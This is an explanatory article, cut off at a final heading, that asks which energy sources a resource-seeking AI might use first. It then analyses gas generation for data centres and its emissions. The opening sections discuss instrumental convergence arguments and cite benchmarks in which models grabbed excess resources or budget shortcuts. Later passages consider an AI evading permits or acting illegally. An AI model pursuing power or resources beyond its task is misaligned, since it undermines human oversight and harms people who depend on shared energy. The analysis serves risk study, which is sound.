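# Which energy sources a power-seeking AI would use first, and what each would do to the environment

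## What does an AI need energy for, and how are the sources compared?

An AI needs electricity to run the chips that train and operate it, and to cool them. Making the chips also takes energy, in mines, smelters and factories. One large AI data centre now needs roughly as much power as a big nuclear reactor delivers. The energy source affects the land, air and electricity grid around it.

People currently choose which energy sources power AI. Some researchers who study the long-term risks of AI have asked what an AI system would do if it acted on its own, because they think a system with almost any large goal would have reason to gather energy, materials and computing power. A resource-seeking AI is one that gathers these resources. Four sources could in principle supply much of its energy: fossil fuels, nuclear fission, solar power and fusion. Analysts disagree about the order in which it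 would use them. The order matters a good deal to everyone else because gas turbines and solar fields affect the landscape and the air differently.

### Why more energy serves almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which used the word "drives" for tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He later illustrated the idea in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would help the robot find better moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot therefore has a reason to acquire both, although nobody wrote either into its goal. Because the goal gives no weight to anyone else's interests, breaking into other people's computers would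 serve it just as well as buying new ones.

Computing power depends on physical resources, including energy. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can still do work. His 2013 essay argues that a rational system prefers to get resources sooner, because it can then use them for longer and keep rivals from using them. The essay also says that such a system has reason to develop better ways of using what already exists, and gives solar and fusion energy as examples. Getting energy quickly and investing for the long term can favour different power plants, which is much of the reason it is hard to predict what such a system would build.

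In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) put the argument in more general form. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists resource acquisition as one of these aims. Bostrom thinks even an agent without competitors would want more than it needs to run its own mind, because extra energy and matter could run that mind faster or for longer, or supply backups and defences. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use surplus resources to repeatedly check that it had really made 32, as long as the checking didn't set back anything else it cared about.

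The argument depends heavily on that last condition. Bostrom adds that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into useful infrastructure, may often find expansion not worthwhile, and that competitors may already hold what a latecomer would want. He also warns that convergence makes an agent's aims predictable but not its specific actions. The argument therefore suggests that an AI would seek more energy, but predicting whether it would use gas or solar first requires facts about turbines, panels and permits.

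### How far the argument reaches

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's definition combines: that resources would help with many goals, and that many agents will in fact pursue them. Agents have several goals at once, so the first claim can be true even if the second is false. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Predictions of catastrophe require the stronger claim that agents will pursue resources to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorem establishes this.

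Some of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's chatbot, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it declined. An answer in conversation is a poor guide to what an autonomous system would do over months of work. The logical gap he points to is still real, but a question about power plants doesn't require the strong claim. A system that lawfully buys ten gigawatts of electricity and means no harm to anyone still affects whether somebody builds gas turbines or covers a valley with solar panels.

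Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He concludes that the thesis holds an element of truth but may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power (control over events, not wattage) they confer without knowing the agent's final goals. The thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. A milder form of the ranking problem applies to energy, even though output can be measured in watts. For example, no one can rank a small gas plant next year against a large solar field in four years without knowing how long the agent can wait to achieve its goal.

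This argument is based on incentives rather than on observations of what AI systems do about energy. The nearest experiments concern computing resources and budgets. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer, across 2,800 completed tasks. On average, an automated judge flagged the models for acquiring more resources than the task needed in 0.87% of tasks. The judge was somewhat too strict, as human reviewers overturned 11 of its 51 overall power-seeking verdicts. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-style tasks with an official route and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut, or breached controls in a similar way, in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

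So the tendency is rare but present in current systems. Both sets of tasks were short, and they don't show how a system would behave with months to plan and large sums to spend. Neither percentage is an estimate of the chance that an AI will seek out a power station.

### Power, energy and some anchors

Power is the rate at which energy is delivered. A watt is one joule per second, so a plant that delivers one gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour, or 3.6 trillion joules. A thousand gigawatts make a terawatt (TW), and a thousand terawatts make a petawatt (PW).

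A power plant's capacity is the most power it can deliver at one moment. Its capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum. The distinction matters most for solar power, because panels produce nothing at night. A gigawatt of panels with a capacity factor of 20% averages 0.2 GW over the year, so a constant demand of one gigawatt needs about five gigawatts of panels, plus storage for the night. Many nuclear plants run at around 90%, so one gigawatt of nuclear capacity is nearly enough to meet the same demand.

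A large AI data centre draws about 1 GW. All the world's data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which is an average of 55 GW. Humanity's total energy use is about 18 to 20 TW, including electricity, the fuel used in cars, furnaces and boilers, and the energy that power plants lose as waste heat. Data centres account for roughly 0.3% of that total.

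The doubling time of an energy supply is how long it takes to become twice as large. Humans now use about 20,000 times as much energy as a 1 GW data centre, so a supply that started at 1 GW would match human use after a little over fourteen doublings. That would take about fourteen years if the supply doubled every year, or about fourteen months if it doubled every month.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher, describes how computing could use far more energy. About 200 PW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, and capturing 5 or 10% of it would provide about a million watts for every living person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, each person's share could power machine thought equivalent to that of 50,000 brains. Shulman assumes computers can reach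 this efficiency because biology already has. On this view, demand for energy could keep growing with no obvious stopping point before the physical limits.

### Three tests for an energy source

The first test is accessibility, meaning whether an agent can use a source with existing equipment, fuel and permission. An AI that begins with money and an internet connection has to buy or rent what others have built, or persuade someone to build it. A gas turbine for sale beside a pipeline is highly accessible. A reactor that still needs a licence and a trained crew is much less so, and no commercial fusion plant is available to buy.

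The next criterion is how fast a source can scale, which depends partly on lead time, the wait from placing an order to the first power, and partly on how much equipment factories can make. A source with short lead times still grows slowly if its only factory makes ten units a year. Energy payback time, which is how long a system must run to produce the energy used to build it, limits how quickly a supply that has to power its own expansion can double.

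The last test is the ceiling, the most energy a source could ever provide. For fuels this is a stock, measured in joules, that runs down with use, while for sunlight it is a continuing flow, measured in watts. The ceiling matters little to an agent at the start of its growth, but it rules out most sources once the agent's energy use has doubled enough times.

### How much there is

The values in the table are rounded. Fuel figures are for heat, and a power plant turns roughly a third to a little over half of that heat into electricity. Sunlight figures are for the light itself, and a good panel converts about a fifth of it. The last two columns show how long each stock would last at a steady 20 TW, which is about today's rate of use, and at fifty times that rate.

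| Source | Ceiling | At 20 TW | At 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels, reserves | 4 × 10²² J | 60 years | 15 months |
| Fossil fuels, resources | at least 3 × 10²³ J | 500 years | 10 years |
| Uranium on land, today's reactors | 4 × 10²¹ J | 6 years | 7 weeks |
| Uranium on land, breeder reactors | 6 × 10²³ J | 1,000 years | 20 years |
| Uranium in seawater, today's reactors | 2 × 10²⁴ J | 3,000 years | 60 years |
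| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 4 × 10²⁶ J | 600,000 years | 13,000 years |
| Lithium on land, for fusion | 3 × 10²⁴ J | 5,000 years | 100 years |
| Lithium in seawater, for fusion | 6 × 10²⁷ J | 10 million years | 200,000 years |
| Deuterium in seawater, for fusion | 10³¹ J | 16 billion years | 300 million years |
| Sunlight reaching the ground, whole Earth | 90 PW | no end | no end |
| Sunlight reaching the ground, land only | 28 PW | no end | no end |

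Reserves are deposits that companies can extract at a profit with present methods. Fossil fuel reserves contain about a trillion tonnes of carbon. Resources include all deposits that geologists know of or expect to find, and for fossil fuels they contain at least seven times as much carbon, mostly in coal.

Known uranium deposits on land would yield surprisingly little energy in today's reactors. They hold about 8 million tonnes, but the reactors split less than 1% of the atoms, so the usable heat is a tenth of what the fossil reserves contain. Breeder reactors, which convert the rest of the uranium into fuel as they run, would raise the yield more than a hundredfold. The oceans hold about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, but at about three parts per billion, and no company extracts it commercially. Fission could supply much more energy only if breeder reactors or seawater extraction were used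 on a large scale.

Fusion has a similar limitation. Most designs fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is plentiful in seawater, with tritium, a heavier form that hardly occurs in nature and that the plant has to make from lithium. The supply of lithium therefore limits how much energy those designs can produce. The enormous figure for deuterium applies only to reactors that fuse deuterium with itself, which is considerably harder.

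Assuming constant use overstates how long the fuels would last if use grew. If use starts at a rate P and doubles every T years, a stock S lasts T × log₂(1 + S ln 2 / (P T)) years. If use starts at 20 TW and doubles every year, the fossil reserves last five and a half years and the full resources a little over eight, even though the resources are more than seven times as large. The same formula applies to every stock in the table, although for the largest of them the heat released by using the fuel would become the limit long before the fuel ran short.

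The table leaves out wind, hydropower and geothermal energy because none of them seems able to lead a very large expansion. Damming every river that engineers could dam would yield under 2 TW on average, a tenth of present energy use. Wind could supply more, with estimates of what turbines near the ground could extract running from about 20 TW to a few hundred. The estimates vary widely because large arrays slow the wind that feeds them. Even the high figure is only four or five doublings above today's total energy use, and far below the sunlight that falls on land. The Earth's interior releases about 47 TW of heat, but it is spread too thinly to collect except where hot rock or water lies near the surface. Deep drilling can also tap the much larger store of heat that rock has built up over millions of years, but the rock around a well cools within decades and the industry has less than 20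 GW of capacity to grow from. Better drilling could still justify adding geothermal to the table, which is not true of the other two. An AI seeking its first gigawatt might well buy it from a dam or wind farm with spare power.

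## What do data-centre builders use when they need power fast?

No AI is known to have bought a gigawatt of power for itself, but the companies that build data centres for AI have bought that much. They can pay almost any price for electricity and lose a great deal of money by waiting, so their purchases are the nearest thing to evidence of what an AI in a hurry would buy. Most of them still use the public grid when they can get a connection. Those that can't get one soon enough have turned to behind-the-meter generation, which means running power plants at the site for its own use. Most of those plants run on natural gas.

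### Announced plants and running plants

Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 American data centres in February 2026 that planned a combined 56 GW of their own generation. The firm works from permits, equipment orders and satellite images. In the second edition, its chief executive, Michael Thomas, raised the count to 59 sites and about 90 GW in June. The planned capacity had reached 97 GW by August, according to Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026).

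In March, the energy research firm BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned gas plants for data centres worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). By November the total had reached 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

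Construction has not started on most of these plants. Of the 90 GW in June, Thomas found that developers had announced 53 GW and held permits for another 32 GW. About 1.1 GW was under construction and 2 GW was running, at four sites. In March, BloombergNEF had also found 2 GW running, but it counted 7.5 GW as under construction. The construction figures probably differ because Thomas looked for work on the power plant itself, and some campuses whose buildings were already going up had no generators on site yet.

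In October Cleanview reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which would put each at around 4 GW. Thomas had expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of the year. Some of the increase may come from better coverage, because Cleanview's list now has more than 100 plants. Even 4 GW is small beside the IEA's figure of 120 GW for data-centre capacity worldwide, which Tom's Hardware reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

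Forecasters expect far less on-site power than developers announce. The analytics firm Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW, or about 36%, of the data-centre demand added in the United States from 2026 to 2030, according to *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026). Serving that demand, plus 3 GW from other industrial sites, would take 31.6 GW of generators, because a site that generates its own power needs spare generators. That capacity is less than a fifth of BloombergNEF's American total.

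Part of the difference is timing, since many announced plants have no target date or one after 2030. But past projects also suggest a low number. According to an estimate by Thomas in Human Progress' *US Data Centers Are Driving a Surge in Gas-Fired Power Projects*, about 30% of proposed American gas plants have historically reached operation. Applying that rate to 165 GW gives about 50 GW. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) reaches a similar number from the pace of grid connections. The American grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year, and at that pace developers would need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the firm's main forecast.

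Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, are more bullish. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Binding orders are much better evidence than press releases, but they don't guarantee that plants will be built. The paper describes buyers who reserve turbines without having a site and then resell their place in the queue. If most of the orders hold, the Enverus forecast will prove too low. It seems reasonable to expect tens of gigawatts by the early 2030s, but not hundreds.

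### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to spin a shaft. A simple-cycle turbine releases the exhaust heat, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water for a second, steam-driven turbine and gets 50 to 80% more electricity from the same fuel. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reports that developers would prefer combined-cycle plants but struggle to get them because of a backlog of several years. Only one of the projects that Thomas reviewed plans to use the very large turbines that such plants normally need.

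The others buy smaller machines. Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted for use on land, while industrial turbines are heavier and designed for land from the start. Piston engines work like car engines but can be more than 14 metres long. Fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Most of the figures below come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), but the lead times for fuel cells and combined-cycle plants come from Haubert.

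| Equipment | Size of one unit | Lead time | Installation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 12–36 months | weeks |
| Piston engine | 0.5–20 MW | 15–24 months | weeks to 10 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | 18–24 months | weeks |
| Large combined-cycle plant | about 400 MW per gas turbine | up to 80 months | 24–30 months |

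Nearly all of the lead time for the small machines is spent waiting for the factory. A buyer who rents an existing machine can skip that wait. The manufacturer GE Vernova claims it can install its trailer-mounted 35 MW turbine in 14 days.

Small units also make a reliable supply cheaper because they need less spare capacity. A site that depends on a single 400 MW turbine loses all its power if the turbine fails, while a site with twenty 20 MW engines loses a twentieth if one fails. According to Haubert, engines and fuel cells need about 1.1 GW of capacity for each gigawatt of demand, and large turbines need about 1.5 GW. Fuel cells cost roughly twice as much per kilowatt as the other small machines, but they emit few of the pollutants that delay permits.

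Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make about 80% of the largest turbines. By September 2026, their earliest open delivery slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. The manufacturers have been slow to expand because orders collapsed after an earlier boom. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before the collapse, and between 2017 and 2022 both GE and Siemens had years below 10 GW. GE Vernova plans to reach 24 GW a year, which would only return it to roughly its 2007 to 2016 level. Four Western firms do most of the casting of turbine blades from specialised nickel alloys, and they also supply jet-engine makers.

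Smaller equipment is less scarce. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines at several AI sites, could build 3.5 GW of engines in 2025 and plans to nearly triple its yearly output, to about 10 GW, by 2030. Latitude Media reported in February 2026 that the investment bank Jefferies expects the world's yearly output of gas turbines and close substitutes to pass 125 GW by 2030. Even an agent that bought every machine would each year add electricity supply equal to less than 1% of humanity's present energy use.

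Developers who can't wait have found unusual substitutes. ProEnergy rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines as 50 MW turbines. The data-centre developer Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft start-up that had never sold a power plant. Others buy another customer's place in the queue. In one publicly documented case, the buyer paid 16% above the contract price, or 46% once all costs were counted. American officials have estimated that retired military aircraft engines could provide up to 40 GW, although nobody knows what condition most of them are in.

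### Colossus, in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted to start up 100,000 AI chips in Memphis, Tennessee, but the local utility would have needed years to supply the power. In June xAI began trucking in gas engines from VoltaGrid, which rents out and runs generators. It also rented 16 MW turbines from Solaris, so it did not have to wait for new ones from the factory. The first chips had power by early September, about four months after work on the site began.

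Running the generators was harder than installing them, because AI training makes thousands of chips start and stop work together. At Colossus 1, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these wear out the shafts of turbines and generators. Holbrook and colleagues report that xAI responded with 150 MW of Tesla batteries, which can react within milliseconds. Colossus 1 later followed a now-common plan, in which generators power the site until it is connected to the grid and then serve as backup.

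xAI made use of a state border to power Colossus 2. The data centre is a few hundred metres inside Tennessee, and its power plant is in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former power-station site that an xAI affiliate bought in July 2025. Mississippi treated the turbines as temporary and let them run for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 its Permit Board approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. The civil rights organisation NAACP is suing xAI, arguing that the turbines were running unlawfully. Cleanview wrote in *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* that by May, satellite images showed nearly 60 turbines across the two sites. Thomas put their combined capacity at about 1.5 GW.

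xAI, which had plenty of money, went from no power supply to the output of a large nuclear reactor in about two years, with equipment that anyone could in principle have rented. Many others would find this hard to copy, because rental fleets are small and xAI took a good part of what was available.

### Vantage, in Virginia

Vantage Data Centers faced the same problem in Sterling, Virginia, in the region with the most data centres in the world. The utility said a grid connection would take many years. Vantage trucked in eight 16.5 MW industrial turbines, 132 MW in total, and has run the site entirely on them, day and night, since September 2025. Residents a few hundred feet away compare the sound to jet engines. Vantage intends to connect to the grid eventually.

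This case is more ordinary than Colossus, so it is probably better evidence of what builders usually do. Vantage had a finished building without electricity, and it could put gas turbines beside it. It didn't need a gigawatt and had no famous owner pushing for a record.

### Why developers chose gas

The most direct cause is the wait for a grid connection. In parts of Virginia, a new data centre can wait seven years. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had requests from large customers for 226 GW in November 2025, nearly four times the figure at the end of 2024. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing new data-centre agreements from March 2023 to July 2025.

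Speculative requests make the queues worse. Each large request needs an engineering study, and developers file with several utilities at once to see which will answer first. In mid-2024 AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68% of them from developers who did not control the land (Pandey et al.).

Waiting for power is expensive because a running data centre earns so much. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay the cloud company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey. At that rate, a gigawatt earns $11.6 billion a year. An off-grid power plant for a gigawatt site costs about $5 billion, which five months of revenue would cover. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a company selling access to its own leading AI model could earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt and repay the plant in 20 days. That looks like a best case, but waiting is expensive even at the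 Nebius rate.

The same arithmetic explains why developers accept inefficient machines. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, the standard American measure of heat, running simple-cycle turbines instead of a combined-cycle plant would waste between $110 million and $180 million of fuel a year for each gigawatt. That is less than 2% of the revenue at Microsoft's price, and less than a developer would lose by opening a week late.

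Developers also need fuel, and the United States has an unusually dense network of pipelines near cheap gas. Five states account for 83% of the capacity in Thomas's June count, most of them close to large gas fields. A company laying a pipeline within Texas deals mainly with one regulator, and Crusoe applied to build its own line to its Abilene site. Ohio created a 45-day approval process for on-site plants, with no public hearing.

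Many of the same developers advertise solar farms or reactors for later, but they have almost always built gas generation first. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes renewables' very small role to the land they need and the difficulty of producing power on demand.

### Which limits would bind an AI?

The supply of equipment would limit almost any buyer. An AI could pay to move up the queue for turbines, but that wouldn't increase the number that factories will finish next year. The same is true of transformers and switchgear, which Jefferies expects to become a bigger obstacle than generators. Data centres also need a lot of this equipment for their own buildings, so a power plant competes for it with the site it serves.

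Skilled workers are just as hard to hire quickly. SemiAnalysis expects American data-centre construction to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Large combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the country has only 10,200 of them. Developers can reduce the problem by assembling equipment in factories, which cuts work on site by about 63%, or by choosing fuel cells, which need none of the scarcest trades. An AI could do both without being more capable than current builders, but it would avoid the shortage completely only if robots could do the work.

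Fuel supply is also a physical limit, although pipelines need many approvals too. A pipeline that passes a site helps only if it has spare capacity. At one Texas campus, the developer has applied for an air permit covering 5,230 MW but has contracted enough gas for about 750 MW of engines. Even a 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana with no compressor stations needs 19 months from its federal filing to first service.

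Unlike the other limits, permits depend on what people will allow. Under American federal rules, a simple-cycle plant that could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year needs a full review, with computer modelling of air quality and a public comment period. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even a plant with good pollution controls would reach that threshold at around 259 MW. The builder of a gigawatt-scale site therefore has to go through the review, divide the site into smaller plants on paper or change technology.

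In November 2025, the developer of Project Jupiter, a New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, applied to build two separate gas plants and promised to keep each plant's emissions just below 250 tons. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides at full capacity, but the developer offered to cap it at 248.9. State officials judged that cap too close to 250 tons to enforce. After about 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

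The site still needed fuel, but the state blocked a planned gas pipeline to it, and the line missed its August deadline without an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. Meanwhile, the state's supreme court suspended the proceedings for the air permit. In New Jersey, Nebius also had permit problems with the 400 MW gas plant for its Microsoft contract and turned to fuel cells.

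An AI that obeys the law would face these delays too. It could write a flawless application in an afternoon but would still have to wait out a 30-day comment period. It could also choose its location as carefully as xAI did.

An AI would find it hard to build a gas plant illegally, because it would still need a manufacturer, a construction crew and a gas company, all of whom can be fined or prosecuted. The gas company can also stop deliveries by closing a valve. Gas plants are difficult to hide, and Cleanview finds unannounced ones from satellite images.

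An AI with a government on its side might not need to wait for permits. But developers can wait for a permit and a turbine at the same time, so a permit that takes a year often adds little delay when the engines take 18 months to arrive. The AI would gain more by skipping the grid queue. It might then not need its own gas plant, because it could take power that existing plants already produce, leaving less for whoever was using it.

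### How far the comparison carries over

Data-centre builders are a decent model for an AI that wants its first few gigawatts soon and has to buy them from other people. Their experience suggests that such an AI would use grid power where it was quickly available and gas elsewhere. This order depends on how urgently the AI needs power. Developers hurry because customers will pay them now and rivals could overtake them. An AI that uses energy to earn money or build more equipment would have similar reasons to hurry, and Omohundro's argument for getting resources early also supports acting quickly. An AI with a distant goal and no competitors could wait for a cheaper source.

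The evidence also comes mostly from the United States, which has more than 90% of the capacity in BloombergNEF's November count. Gas is cheap there and grid connections are slow. In some emerging markets, connections are relatively quick and grid power comes mostly from coal, so a developer in a hurry would end up using coal power from existing plants.

Finally, most of these developers treat gas as temporary. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that BloombergNEF expects most data centres to have a grid connection. Developers can tolerate inefficient machines and a single pipeline because they plan to rely on them for only a few years. An AI that expected to stay off the grid would have to care much more about who controls the pipeline. All of these companies have also been choosing among sources that can deliver roughly a gigawatt within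 about two years, and none has needed a supply that could keep doubling for a decade.

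## What do gas and coal plants do to air, climate and land?

The gas generators that builders can get quickly burn more fuel per unit of electricity than the large plants they would have to wait for. An AI that copied the builders would therefore emit more carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilowatt-hour than one that waited for large plants. The difference depends mainly on the plant's efficiency and how much of its gas leaks before it is burned.

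### Emissions per kilowatt-hour

Burning gas releases about 0.18 kg of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so how much a gas plant emits per kilowatt-hour of electricity depends on its efficiency, the share of that heat it turns into electricity. A simple-cycle turbine with an efficiency of 32% emits about 0.56 kg (0.18 ÷ 0.32), and a combined-cycle plant at 50% emits 0.36 kg. Coal releases nearly twice as much CO2 as gas for the same heat, and a typical coal plant turns only a third of that heat into electricity, so it emits about 1 kg per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

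Leaks make gas worse than these figures suggest. Natural gas is mostly methane, which escapes from wells, processing plants and pipelines, and some of it passes through engines unburned. Over a century, a tonne of methane traps about 30 times as much heat as a tonne of CO2, so analysts count it as 30 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Each 1% of the gas that leaks then adds about 0.02 kg per kilowatt-hour of heat. If L is the percentage that leaks and η is the efficiency, a gas plant's emissions in kilograms per kilowatt-hour are roughly

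(0.18 + 0.02 × L) ÷ η

A leak rate of 9% would double the plant's effect on the climate.

*Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the gas generators that off-grid data centres could use. Hausfather, a climate scientist, took efficiencies from manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that 2.3% of American gas leaks before it reaches the generator. For piston engines, he added the 2.8% of methane that passes through unburned, a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He estimated emissions of about 705 kg of CO2-equivalent per megawatt-hour for simple-cycle turbines and 740 kg for piston engines. The other values in the table come from the formula and typical efficiencies, with an allowance for methane that escapes from coal mines.

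| Plant | Efficiency | CO2 alone (kg/MWh) | With methane, over 100 years | With methane, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 32% | 560 | 705 | 940 |
| Piston engine | 38% | 470 | 740 | 1,190 |
| Fuel cell | 49% | 370 | 460 | 620 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 50% | 360 | 450 | 600 |
| Coal plant | 33% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,150 |

Piston engines use fuel more efficiently than simple-cycle turbines but are slightly worse for the climate because some methane passes through them unburned. The last column counts methane at about 80 times the effect of CO2, based on its warming over 20 years. By that measure, an engine is about as bad as a coal plant. Methane breaks down in roughly a decade, while much of the CO2 stays in the air for centuries, so the 20-year column is the better guide to how fast the climate will warm in the near future and the 100-year column is more useful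 for judging lasting damage.

The leak rate is the least certain of these inputs. Surveys from aircraft and satellites have found rates below 1% in parts of Appalachia and several percent in parts of the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. A simple-cycle turbine would emit about 625 kg per megawatt-hour at a 1% leak rate and 875 kg at 5%. Leaked gas is lost revenue, but a small leak from a remote well can cost more to find than the gas is worth. The company that loses the gas is also usually not the one running the data centre, so an AI would have little reason to care about leaks if it bought gas without owning the wells.

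### Compared with the grid

Hausfather compares off-grid generators with average grid power in Texas, in the PJM region (a grid that stretches from New Jersey to Illinois) and in the United States. His grid averages include the grid's own gas leaks, methane from coal mines and 3% transmission losses. Engines and simple-cycle turbines emit 63 to 80% more than these averages. Without counting methane, the gap would be 31 to 63%. Fuel cells and on-site combined-cycle plants emit only 7 to 10% more than the US average.

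Few developers are choosing the cleaner options. In Cleanview's data, simple-cycle turbines make up about 46% of planned capacity, engines 34% and fuel cells 14%, with almost no combined-cycle plants. Developers have named their equipment for only about 30% of that capacity, so these shares could change considerably.

The grid average is an imperfect comparison, because the plants that increase their output to serve a new data centre are often gas or coal plants. A fairer comparison may be with a new combined-cycle plant that a utility builds to meet the same demand. Engines and simple-cycle turbines still emit well over 1.5 times as much as that plant, so the conclusion holds. It would not hold if the utility kept an old coal plant open instead.

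Hausfather also repeated the comparison for seven regions where developers are building, using local leak rates. In six of them, off-grid engines and turbines emitted 36 to 95% more than the local grid. In the seventh, Cheyenne, Wyoming, emissions were about equal because coal produces nearly 60% of the grid's electricity. China has a much larger coal-heavy grid. The IEA expects coal to supply about half of the electricity for Chinese data centres at the end of the decade, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. An AI that took the quickest grid connection there could therefore do more damage than it would with its own gas turbines in Texas.

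### How much the planned plants would emit

Data centres' emissions have been fairly low so far. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 of the largest American data centres caused about 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 between May 2024 and April 2025 (Brownstein, *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*). Nearly all of them used grid power, about 54% of it from fossil fuels.

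Estimates for the planned gas plants are many times higher. The Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, counted 74 plants with 143 GW of capacity. *The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) puts the plants' potential emissions at 662 million short tons of greenhouse gases a year, or about 600 million tonnes. BloombergNEF estimated 345 million tonnes for the American share of its 181 GW, according to TASR's *Dátové centrá pre AI chcú postaviť vlastné elektrárne*. Emissions would reach these totals only if developers built every plant on the lists.

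BloombergNEF's total is lower even though it covers more capacity, at about 2.1 million tonnes a year per gigawatt against 4.2 million for Bird and colleagues. Most of the difference probably comes from how much each estimate assumes the plants run. Bird and colleagues used air permits where they existed, and a permit application normally gives a plant's pollution at its maximum allowed output all year. Running all year without stopping, a gigawatt of simple-cycle turbines would emit 4.9 million tonnes of CO2 and a gigawatt of combined-cycle turbines 3.2 million, so their average fits a mixture of the two running almost constantly. Real sites keep spare generators and rarely use all their capacity at once.

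BloombergNEF's rate may be too low, however. It is close to the rate implied by an AFP report in Gulf News, which said 97 GW of plants would easily emit more than 200 million tons of CO2 a year even on very conservative assumptions. The rate would suit sites that switch to the grid after a few years and keep their generators as backup, but BloombergNEF analyst Mark Daly warned, according to TASR, that developers might keep running the generators after the switch because it is profitable.

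In October 2026 the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, projected that CO2 emissions from the entire American power sector would reach 2.1 billion tonnes by 2030, up 42% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *US data centers could wipe out 15 years' worth of progress*. The increase of about 620 million tonnes is similar to the total from Bird and colleagues, but this is mostly a coincidence, since the Sierra Club also counts plants that supply the grid. The Sierra Club seems to assume that most pending data centres will be built, and the same article quotes Brendan Pierpont of the research group Energy Innovation, who doubts that anyone can predict how many will go ahead. Turbine makers would struggle to deliver enough machines by 2030.

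Estimates that depend less on announcements are lower. The 60 largest data centres under construction by leading American technology companies would add 101.5 million tons of CO2 a year, according to a Financial Times analysis in Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction*. Cornell researchers expect the American data-centre build-out to add at most 44 million tonnes by 2030, as Truthout's *Data Center Boom Is Fueling an Expansion of Natural Gas Projects* reports.

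If past completion rates hold, about 50 GW of BloombergNEF's American list will get built. Running at 60% of capacity and emitting 700 kg per megawatt-hour, those plants would release about 180 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year, or 3% of present American emissions. Hausfather cites a higher estimate for the same capacity from Olya Irzak of the company Frost Methane, 380 million tonnes over 18 months, or about 250 million a year. Either amount would seriously set back American climate policy but change the world's total emissions only slightly.

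### What people nearby breathe

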